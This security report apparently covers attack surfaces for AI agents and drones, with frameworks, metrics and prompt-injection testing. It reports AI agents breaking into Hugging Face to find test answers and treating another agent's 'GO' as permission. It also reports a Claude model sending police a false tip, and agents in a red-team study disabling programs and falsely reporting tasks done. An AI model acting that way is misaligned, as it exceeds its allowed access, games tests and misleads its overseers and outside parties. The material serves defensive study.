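OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they set up a shared message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Greenblatt (2026), reporting on an independent investigation by the research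 groups METR and Redwood Research, says that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and some looked for the answers on other companies' systems. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have made this behaviour more likely.

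Goals also passed between the agents. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. Wu and colleagues suggest that a failure can spread through a group in this way even if few agents would start it, and the exchange over "GO" fits their explanation. But most of the activity came from copies of one model, many of them facing tasks they could not solve, so some agents may have reached the same idea separately. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the activity spread between agents and how much arose separately.

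OpenAI had run the tests without many of the safeguards it uses in its public products. When it later tested the standard ChatGPT set-up, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already improved that monitoring based on the incident, so this result is weaker evidence of how well it would detect a new kind of incident.

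*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four less damaging cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model may have had no way to reach an outside system.

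A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier four. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of them. In one, the developers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

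Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. In the tip, the model falsely claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. Anthropic discovered the submission more than two months later, a delay the police department called unacceptable. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, after the October disclosures, US officials said AI companies must notify the organisations affected by such incidents.

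An attacker could also provoke such actions deliberately, by giving agents like OpenAI's a task they could not complete honestly or by posting a false "GO" on a board they trusted. No outsider did either in July, but OpenAI concedes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents and could be manipulated as a result. Using agents adds this exposure, because a fixed program given an unsolvable task would report an error or run until someone stopped it.

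A skilled human intruder could also have used the weaknesses in Hugging Face's servers, which need fixing whoever the intruder is. But a company that considers only attackers with a reason to target it would probably not have expected hundreds of agents looking for test answers. The Philadelphia police probably would not have expected a murder tip from a program practising on web pages either.

Companies can make such behaviour harder to provoke by giving agents an acceptable way to fail. OpenAI now trains its models to recognise broken tasks and either ask for clarification or stop safely. The power company could likewise tell its agent to leave a repair order unfiled and notify an engineer whenever it can't find the right part number. It would also have to avoid judging the agent only by the number of orders filed, because that would discourage it from stopping.

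## Listing and measuring the attack surface

The power company could defend its image model, its agent and its radio links well and still leave a route open to attackers because nobody had listed it. Security assessors therefore begin by listing the places where data enters or leaves a system, the people who can influence that data, and the harm they could do with it. The list also lets the company compare two designs before buying either.

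### Building the inventory

The assessor first decides what counts as part of the system. It is safer to include everything that can change the result the company cares about, a correct repair order, than to consider only the drone. The agent, the work system and the contractor who labelled the training photographs all affect which repairs get done. Some of these parts will belong to other firms. The company can't inspect a vendor's servers, but it can record what it assumes about them, as *Threat Modeling for AI* recommends, and revisit those assumptions if the vendor reports a break-in.

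The assessor then draws a data-flow diagram, with boxes for programs and stored data and arrows for the data that passes between them. One chain of arrows runs from the light that reaches the camera, through the image model and the agent, to the repair order. Other arrows show where the training photographs and old maintenance notes enter the system. Data flows that occur only a few times a year, such as software updates and retraining, are the easiest to forget. Outgoing data needs arrows too, because attackers can use those paths to steal information, as the EchoLeak attack did when it got a company's secrets out through the display of an image.

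Beside each arrow, the assessor lists everyone who can change the data, which often includes people other than its owner. Contractors write the company's maintenance notes, and anyone can paint one of its pylons. The degree of control also matters. According to *Threat Modeling for AI*, someone with full control of one component usually has weaker control of the whole. For example, a tool's supplier can write anything in the tool's description, which becomes part of a language model's input. But the supplier can't delete the developer's instructions this way, so it can influence the model's output but not dictate it.

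The assessor also records every permission each part has, including those nobody expects it to use. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from four other countries, describes an imaginary procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Its owner reviews that access only once, at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted account.

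The inventory of an agent's tools can go out of date while the agent is running. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, an agent can discover new tools as it works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the agent chooses a tool by its description, so a malicious server can describe a harmless tool and supply a harmful one. The inventory is reliable only if other software blocks every tool that isn't on an approved list.

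Finally, the assessor traces each path from someone who can write data to an action that matters, and labels the path as inherited, amplified or added. Some paths need more than one label. For example, the contractors' notes can carry planted instructions, as well as false facts that would fool a human engineer.

### Comparing the frameworks

Even a careful assessor can look at an arrow and miss the attack that uses it, so many assessors work through a published framework. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each of five frameworks would lead an assessor to four attacks they had never heard of.

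| Framework | Stolen password | Pattern painted on a pylon | Instruction planted in a note | Boxes that make a planner stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NIST taxonomy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asset-centric modelling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lancaster matrices | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, is a checklist of six threats: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An assessor considers all six for each part of the diagram. This works well for passwords and unsigned commands to the motors, but badly for a painted pylon, because the camera records the paint accurately and nobody has tampered with any data. An assessor who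 already knows about adversarial examples can file them under spoofing or tampering, but the checklist wouldn't lead other assessors to think of them.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, covers such attacks directly. It arranges techniques by the stages of an attack, from gathering information to causing harm. *Threat Modeling for AI* criticises this approach because defenders have to check, one attack at a time, whether every step is possible on their own product. They also need to see inside parts that may belong to other firms.

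The catalogue has gaps too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compared seven groups of attacks on agents with ATLAS and found no direct equivalent for harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, had no separate categories for agent memory or messages between agents in its 2025 list of top risks for language-model applications. It has since published a list for agents.

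NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, revised in 2025, sorts attacks by the type of model, the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Its precise terms for these capabilities are its most useful part for an inventory. They distinguish control over training data from control over labels alone and from the ability to send queries. The taxonomy does not cover stolen passwords or planners that follow fixed rules.

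*Threat Modeling for AI* proposes the reverse of ATLAS's approach, with defenders starting from the weaknesses in their own product. They record how each weakness could affect eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, validation criteria, validation results, and hyperparameters (settings such as model size and training speed). They also choose from nine degrees of control, which distinguish, for example, reading a whole dataset from inferring some of its properties. They can then check each new attack against this record. But the method needs a weakness to start from. In the experiment with the roadside boxes, the planner applied its rules correctly to accurate data, so an engineer might well have found nothing to record.

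Researchers at Lancaster University reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) and arranged attacks in three matrices. The first is organized by the stages of a model's life, and the second by the layers of the machine (perception, planning and control). The third traces paths from a weakness of AI, such as its need for large datasets, to real-world harm.

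Lopez Pellicer and colleagues assign attacks to layers based partly on the attacker's aim. They place a misread stop sign in the planning layer, because the car still detects a sign but plans the wrong manoeuvre, and a T-shirt that hides a pedestrian in the perception layer. Both attacks fool a perception model, so an engineer who used the matrix to find the part that needs fixing could start in the wrong place. The matrices also focus on cameras and contain little about language-model agents.

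None of the five helps much with failures that arise between parts, such as two drones that keep retreating from each other. For these, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA-Sec, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The assessor starts with the losses to avoid, lists the commands that people and machines give, and works out when each command would be dangerous, for instance if it comes too late or never stops. The assessor can then see that the rule "back away from other drones" is dangerous when two drones both follow it. The power company would do best to use STRIDE for its ordinary computers, ATLAS for its models and STPA-Sec for the fleet as a whole.

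### A formal measure of the surface

An inventory might show that one design has 30 entry points and another has 20, but the 20 could still be worse. Michael Howard's original way of measuring Windows used 20 features that attackers had often exploited, with weights based on past attacks. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, wanted a method that worked on other software and needed no history of attacks. They define the attack surface as three sets:

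⟨M, C, I⟩

M contains the entry and exit points, which are the procedures in a program that receive data from outside or send it out. A procedure that checks a password counts as an entry point even if another procedure collected the password first. C contains the channels, such as network connections, through which an attacker reaches those procedures. I contains the untrusted data, which are stored items, such as files, that both the program and an attacker can use.

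Program A has a larger attack surface than program B if A has everything in B's three sets and at least one item more. The paper proves that, in the same environment and with everything else equal,

attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B).

The same attacker can try every potential attack on A that is possible on B, and at least one more. The proof is that any sequence of actions that can occur with B can also occur with A, and A's extra item allows at least one sequence that B does not.

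The theorem has two limits. A potential attack is any sequence in which data enters or leaves the program, even an ordinary login, so having more potential attacks doesn't necessarily mean having more successful ones. The theorem also applies only when one surface contains the other, so it can't rank the two drones, each of which has routes that the other lacks.

For such cases, Manadhata and colleagues give each item a weight, its damage potential d divided by the effort e that an attacker needs, and add up the weights in each set:

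⟨Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i)⟩

The damage potential of a procedure depends on the permissions it runs with, and the effort needed to use it in an attack depends on the access rights an attacker must first have. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) explain in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* that simply counting procedures would be misleading, because a procedure with full control of the computer is more useful to an attacker than one with few permissions. They also warn that the metric leaves out side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for example through how long a calculation takes.

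The researchers measured two programs for transferring files (FTP servers) and two for delivering email (IMAP servers).

| Program | Entry and exit points | Channels | Untrusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD 1.2.10 (files) | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD 2.6.2 (files) | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |
| Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 (email) | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus 2.2.10 (email) | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

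Wu-FTPD has a 25% larger attack surface than ProFTPD for entry and exit points, while ProFTPD's is 7% larger for untrusted data. Manadhata and colleagues advise choosing according to the harm that matters most. Someone worried about an attacker gaining control of the server would pick ProFTPD, and someone worried about the files on it would pick Wu-FTPD.

These figures are given to two decimal places but are less precise than that. The researchers assigned the underlying numbers from their own knowledge of the software. They also left out the FTP servers' indirect entry points because they had no tool to find them automatically, so the scores are too low. A survey of 20 system administrators and an analysis of 110 Microsoft security bulletins supported most of the choices behind the method. But a buyer would most like to know whether programs with higher scores suffer more attacks, and the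 researchers had not checked this.

### Counting the two drones

The same sums, with illustrative weights, give a rough comparison of the power company's piloted and self-routing drones. Damage is 1, 2 or 4 for low, medium or high, allowing for the chance that a person would notice the attack in time. Effort is 1 for something anyone could do, 2 if it takes special equipment or a contractor's password, and 4 if it takes a company account or a break-in at a supplier. Each attack route appears only once, and phone calls to the pilot count as a channel, although the formal metric covers only software.

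| Route | Set | Piloted drone | Self-routing drone | Effect of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login for flight plans | Entry point | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | Amplified |
| Login for repair orders | Entry point | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | Inherited |
| Software updates | Entry point | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | Amplified |
| Image model | Entry point | None | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 | Added |
| Radio commands | Channel | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | Reduced |
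| Phone calls to the pilot | Channel | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | None | Removed |
| Satellite signals | Channel | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | Amplified |
| Map and weather services | Channel | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | Amplified |
| Old maintenance notes | Untrusted data | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | Inherited for false facts, added for instructions |
| Training photographs | Untrusted data | None | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | Added |

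The piloted drone scores ⟨1.75, 5.25, 1⟩ for entry points, channels and data, and the self-routing drone scores ⟨6.5, 2.75, 4⟩. Autonomy enlarges the surface for entry points and data but roughly halves it for channels. The self-routing drone accepts only a signed order to land, so an attacker can't fly it by radio, and it has no pilot for a caller to deceive.

The size of the difference depends heavily on the guessed effort of attacking the image model. That effort is set at 1 because anyone can paint a pylon, so the image model contributes 4 of the 6.5. But designing a pattern that works takes skill, and raising the effort to 4 would lower the entry-point score to 3.5, which is still twice the piloted drone's.

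The sums are more useful for judging a change to one design. If the company lets its agent read landowners' emails, anyone could send one and the damage could be high, so the new item adds 4 to the data score, doubling it. An engineer can calculate this before giving the agent access to the emails.

The metric works less well for software updates. A malicious update could do great damage to either drone, so both get the same score. On an unattended drone, the update might go unnoticed for much longer, which increases the exposure, but the ratio does not account for time.

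### Where the metric fails for AI components

The image model is a single entry point that accepts an unlimited variety of photographs. A login page also accepts endless different passwords, but an engineer can sort them into a few cases, such as right, wrong and too long, and test each one. Nobody can do this with photographs. The model adds one to the count of entry points whether it gives wrong outputs for a handful of possible images or for billions.

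Damage potential is also hard to assign. The formal method bases it on a procedure's permissions, so the image model would score low because it has hardly any and only returns "damaged" or "intact". The table rates it high because the rating covers the whole chain, including the agent that causes harm by acting on the model's answer.

The permissions an attacker gains through a language-model agent depend on what the model has learned to refuse. Two agents with the same tools and inputs get the same attack-surface score even if one resists planted instructions and the other obeys them. A vendor can also change the model, and possibly what it refuses, without adding or removing an entry point.

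Manadhata and colleagues compare their measure to a calculation of risk in which each weight is multiplied by the probability p that an attack on that item succeeds. They set p to 1 everywhere because it is very hard to estimate how likely ordinary code is to contain an undiscovered flaw. With language models, testers can at least estimate p for a known set of attacks. If p is taken from the success rates in Gray Swan's December tests, the landowners' emails would add 4 × 0.023, or about 0.09, for the most resistant of the four models and 4 × 0.943, or about 3.8, for the least resistant. These numbers depend on the attacks in the test, and a determined attacker will try others.

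A further difficulty appears in the original paper. Suppose one system has 1,000 entry points that each score 1, while another has a single entry point that scores 999. The first has the higher total, but most people would consider it safer. Manadhata and colleagues reply that the metric is for comparing similar systems, where such extremes shouldn't arise. But a company creates this kind of extreme when it replaces many simple programs with one agent that holds all their permissions.

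### Measures made for agents

Recent measures focus on what an agent can do at a given moment. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) add up the risks of the tools that the agent can currently see. A tool that only reads scores 0, a change that is easy to reverse scores 1, and an action that is irreversible, visible to outsiders or moves money scores 4. While the repair-order agent looks up a part number, it does not need to file orders, answer emails or schedule flights. If it can see a tool for each of those three tasks and each tool scores 4, the total is 12. If other software hides the three tools during the lookup and then reveals only the filing tool, the total is 0 during the lookup and 4 afterwards. An agent with no tools would also score 0, so Iyer and Babu also measure how often the software hides a tool that the agent needs.

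A score of 0 for reading is too low. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a file reader and an email sender, which are each harmless alone but together can be used to steal a company's documents. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their ratings don't capture such combinations.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun measure privilege-escalation distance, the smallest number of steps between untrusted data and a privileged action. If a landowner's email goes straight to the agent that files orders, the distance is two, from the email to the agent and from the agent to the filing tool. Adding a separate agent that reads the emails first makes it three. The distance is three whether that first agent passes on free text, which can carry planted instructions, or only a complaint category from a fixed list, which keeps them out. The measure is good for finding dangerously short paths,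 but it doesn't show that a longer path is safe.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) grades attacks by how far they get, on a five-level scale that starts at no effect. At the fourth level, an attack reaches the isolated environment where the agent runs but not the host computer. The levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, so an average of the levels reached by several attacks would mean little, and the worst level reached is more informative.

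To decide what to fix first, a company also needs to know how likely and how harmful each attack is. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, start with a harm and draw an attack tree, which branches into the goals an attacker must achieve and the possible routes to each goal. An attacker will take the easiest route to each goal but must achieve all the goals, so

likelihood of the harm = the lowest, across all goals, of the likelihood of the easiest route.

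Van hamme and colleagues applied this to a developer who uses the agent program OpenClaw to answer customers' emails. A dishonest customer who wants other customers' data has to take control of the agent and then get the data out. They rated this risk very high, scoring it 9. Cutting the agent's command-line tool off from the internet left the score at 9, because the agent could still email the data or put it in the address of an image that the messaging app would fetch. Restricting whom the agent could email and cleaning the web addresses in its messages lowered the score to 3, even though taking control of the agent was no harder.

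The likelihoods are expert judgements, and Van hamme and colleagues warn that their rule may understate the risk when several moderately easy routes exist. Even so, the example is a good argument for counting ways out as carefully as ways in, because a company that blocked only the most obvious exit would have spent money without reducing its risk.

All these measures describe a system at one moment. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, instead treat unpatched flaws as a queue:

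flaws next month = flaws this month + new flaws − flaws that someone patches or exploits.

If ten new flaws appear each month and a company patches eight, the queue of unpatched flaws grows by two a month until attackers start to exploit them. Yun and colleagues call the length of this queue the attack surface, which is one of the narrower uses of the term. They tested their queue model on more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that some took far longer to patch than most. In the model, successful attacks can increase even if AI speeds up the discovery, exploitation and patching of flaws equally. This is partly because if twice as many flaws appear and attackers exploit the same share of them, there are twice as many break-ins.

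### What governments and regulators ask for

The five-country guidance on agents is not legally binding. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was still urging organisations to read it. The agencies recommend managing agent security within existing cybersecurity work and modelling threats before deployment, using up-to-date lists such as ATLAS and OWASP's. They acknowledge that these lists may miss some attacks unique to agents, and they do not ask for a numerical score. They also want organisations to limit each agent to the permissions its task needs, and to check those permissions at every request instead of once at the start.

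The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and that a person should approve any high-impact action. Deciding on power line repairs is not a low-risk task, so the company would go against this advice if its agent filed orders alone. Having an engineer approve each order would only partly solve the problem, because the worst mistake is an order that the agent never files. The engineer would also have to check some of the photographs that the image model had labelled "intact".

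Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the operation of electricity supplies, and the insulator model might be one. Such systems must be resilient against attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses and change the systems' use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A provider could use an inventory to show which of these apply, but the article doesn't prescribe how to measure them. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for many high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply, so companies need to check which date now applies.

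Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, and to assess the risks to each type of vehicle before approval. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States hasn't joined the UN agreement behind it. An annex lists threats, including forged satellite-positioning messages, and manufacturers must also consider relevant risks that the annex leaves out. They must keep watching for new attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. This continuing duty suits self-driving cars well, because a new version of a perception model can change what an attacker can do even if the car gains no new connections.

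## Testing the attack surface and interpreting the results

With an inventory, the power company knows which routes an attacker could try, but not which of them work. Testers have to attack the system to learn that, and their results depend heavily on how hard they try.

### Turning a route into a trial

To test whether an old maintenance note can lead the system to cancel a repair order, testers first decide what their hypothetical attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the whole model, including its weights, from those who can only send it inputs. Some of the second group also see the score the model gives each possible output, so they can tell whether a failed attack came close.

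Testers separately choose how much access the attacker has to the rest of the system. Kim and colleagues distinguish outsiders who can only alter material the agent may fetch, people who can write part of the user's request, and insiders who can reach the agent's memory or model. A contractor who can only write maintenance notes that the agent may fetch counts as an outsider, even with a company password.

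In the 21 vehicle studies that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reviewed, the attacker usually knew everything about the model and nothing about the rest of the vehicle. Such complete knowledge of the model is realistic only if the model has leaked or the attacker has a close copy. Testers should still start with an attacker who knows the design and its defences, because secrets can leak. They can then repeat the test with a weaker attacker to judge how likely the attack is.

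The testers also have to define harm at the level of the whole system. A mislabelled photograph is an error in one component, and the harm occurs when a cracked insulator goes unrepaired as a result. For agents, *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an attack counts as prompt injection only if its result goes beyond what the text's owner has the authority to decide. A job applicant may describe their own skills in a CV, for example, but text in the CV should not be able to make a recruiting agent hire them. By this rule, a note that cancels other people's orders is an injection, but a contractor's false part number is not. The false number still means that the crew arrives with the wrong part, so the company should test for both attacks and count them separately.

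Software should be able to check the result, for instance by looking up whether an order has changed from "open" to "cancelled". Nasr and colleagues warn that AI models used as judges can be fooled, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. *MetaPI* counts an attack as successful once the agent requests the harmful tool call, even if the call never goes through. That is a fair measure of the model, but the company also needs to know whether its work system would have blocked the call.

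Testers start with single components because those tests are quick to run. A computer can run thousands of altered photographs through the image model overnight, and the testers can then try the most promising ones on the assembled system, including its permission checks and any people who might notice the attack. Both stages are necessary because a component test alone can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. The stop-sign attacks, for example, fooled a detector in most frames but did not make the simulated car run a sign.

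For every trial, the testers record the note as stored, what the agent retrieved, the tool call, the work system's reply and the final state of the order. If the attack fails, testers can see from the record where it stopped. An agent that read the planted line and ignored it resisted the attack, but one that never retrieved the note avoided it only by chance. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measures that testers can calculate from such records, including the rate of unsafe actions and the time taken to contain an attack.

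Testers also need to record normal operation for comparison. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, each 13-second run on a small robot car consisted of five seconds of normal driving and eight of attack, while software logged the steering, processing time and frame rate. False steering commands turned the car without slowing its computer. Attacks that delayed or dropped camera frames lowered the frame rate but barely affected the steering.

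### Bugs and probabilities

If a tester finds a request that gets past a login check, the same request will normally get past it every time. After correcting the code, a developer can send the request again and confirm that it fails, which shows that particular hole is closed.

A note that an attacker plants for a language model to read may work in one run out of fifty, because the model's output varies and so does the other text it reads. The result of a test is therefore a success rate. There is no faulty line of code to correct, and Dstl points out that it can be hard to know how to change a learned algorithm that fails a test. Retraining might cut the success rate of one wording from 2% to 0.5% and leave the rate of another unchanged.

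Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. Then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. An attacker who emails a company's AI agent once a night makes 100 attempts in just over three months.

The other calculation is for a test in which every attack failed. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

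upper limit on p, with 95% confidence ≈ 3/n.

If 300 attack trials all fail, a company can rule out only success rates above about 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker has a 63% chance of breaking in at least once over 100 attempts. Ruling out rates above 0.01% would take 30,000 trials with no successful attack.

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. From the 4.7% rate, the first formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The second figure is much too high, probably because some tasks were easy to attack and others resisted every attempt. If attacks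 always succeed on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, the overall rate stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. An average doesn't show whether successes are spread evenly or concentrated in a few tasks, so testers should also report the rate for each task.

Repeating the same wordings also makes the 3/n rule less reliable. If 300 trials consist of 30 wordings tried ten times each, they may provide little more information than 30 independent trials, and the limit would then be closer to 10% than 1%.

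### When the attacker adapts

An adaptive attacker breaks the assumptions more dangerously, by dropping what failed and building on what nearly worked, so p rises from one attempt to the next. The 3/n limit also covers only attacks like the ones in the test. The attacker will look for other kinds, and testers can't randomly sample attacks that nobody has invented yet.

But they can imitate the process. A person or an attacking program writes an attack, runs it against the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to write the next one. Nasr and colleagues did this to 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table shows some of these results beside two later ones.

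| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Not reported | 71% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Same | 0% | 28% | *AutoDojo* |
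| Progent | Checks each tool call against fixed rules | 4.2% | 2.6% | Narisetty and colleagues |

The table shows three attack success rates against PIGuard. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which tested ten defences with a search designed to use little computing power, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on one model but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues used far more computing power and reached 71%. The models also differed, so computing power may not explain the whole gap, but a success rate means little unless the testers state how much the attacker knew and how much computing power the attack used. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller average difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. On one small model, the best attack on each defence succeeded on average 21.7% of the time when fixed and 41.8%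 when adaptive.

Human attackers are still worth including in tests. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario. The automated search had a success rate of only 69% on a subset of the scenarios.

A search for attacks may fail because the search was weak rather than because the defence was strong. *RAISED* (2026) describes testing its own defence with an automated optimiser that never got any signal about which attacks were closer to working. The paper does not count the failed runs as evidence of robustness. This is unusually careful, since it could easily have reported zero successful attacks.

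Progent is the exception in the table. It enforces rules in ordinary software, so an attacker who fools the model still has to find a harmful action that the rules allow. Without it, fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time. The adaptive attack did no better than the fixed ones, but it may have been weak, since Narisetty and colleagues used one small model and a single handwritten template. They call the result one small data point and leave stronger attacks for later work.

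Security also has to be weighed against usefulness, because an agent that does nothing is safe. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks in simulated phone apps, among other settings, and none combined strong security with strong performance. With no defence, attacks succeeded 50% of the time and the agent scored 82.5% on ordinary tasks. Spotlighting halved the attack success rate and reduced performance by only about two points. CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, stopped every attack, but the agent's score fell to 33.7%. Difficulties in delivering attacks to CaMeL also affected its result. CaMeL reduced performance far less on the AgentDojo tasks, so the loss depends on the tasks as well as the defence.

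The attacking program in these tests had at most 12 rounds to improve each attack, which probably explains why Spotlighting looks so much better here than in the table. Attacks succeeded less often against newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 than against the default model, but still more than 20% of the time.

### Two weeks with six agents

Few published assessments cover a whole system with all its connections in place. *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) did this by putting six agents in a live laboratory and inviting people to break them. The review of attacks by Truong-Le and colleagues has the same title.

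All six agents used OpenClaw, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, an email account, long-term memory and access to a chat server where its owner, other people and other agents could write to it. The agents could run any command, use their tools without restrictions and rewrite their own instructions.

Twenty AI researchers tested the agents for two weeks with both ordinary and hostile requests. They impersonated owners, applied social pressure, tried to exhaust the agents' resources and planted instructions in outside files and memory. Getting the agents to work also took much effort, since people often had to install software for them.

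The researchers describe eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to one another. One agent that was supposed to protect a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they hadn't. A tester who relied on the agents' reports would have wrongly recorded those tasks as finished.

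Five more cases describe attacks that failed. For example, an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email, and an attempt to inject instructions through a broadcast message did not work.

The researchers describe eleven failures and five successful defences, but they chose which cases to include and did not count all their attempts. The study therefore gives no success rates, and the 69% share of failures among these cases is not a failure rate. The study does establish that these failures can happen, since one example of each is enough to show that.

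The study also did not compare the agents with human assistants, who might obey a stranger convincingly posing as the boss, so some of the exposure may predate AI agents. The researchers did not test a second set of agents with narrower permissions either, which would have shown how much harm that old precaution prevents. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, the software changed partway through, and people prompted most of the agents' actions. The results are therefore a poor guide to what such agents do when left alone for a weekend, which is how the power company would use its own.

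### Recordings, simulators and roads

The cheapest way to test a driving system is to play it recorded sensor data. The recording does not respond to the system's commands, so if the software steers slightly left, the next picture is the same as if it had not. *AD²* calls this open-loop testing. In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a road, each command changes what the sensors receive next, so small errors can build up.

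In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested 72 disturbances to camera images and laser data, such as fog, glare and random noise. They applied them first to recordings, then to recordings replayed on the car's own computers, and finally to live sensor data while a full-size Volkswagen drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h. The project took more than 740 test runs and 48 hours of driving.

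Results from the recordings were a poor predictor of failures on the road. Simulated raindrops caused about eight times as much steering error in the recordings as a filter that sharpens fine detail, yet the car finished the route with the raindrops at full strength and crashed when the filter was applied. With the laser scanner, a disturbance that removed about a quarter of the detections never caused a failure, while one that left 96% of them intact caused a failure at every strength tested. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked cars briefly vanish from the data and reappear. These gaps, which an average over all frames hides, may have kept the planner from settling on a path.

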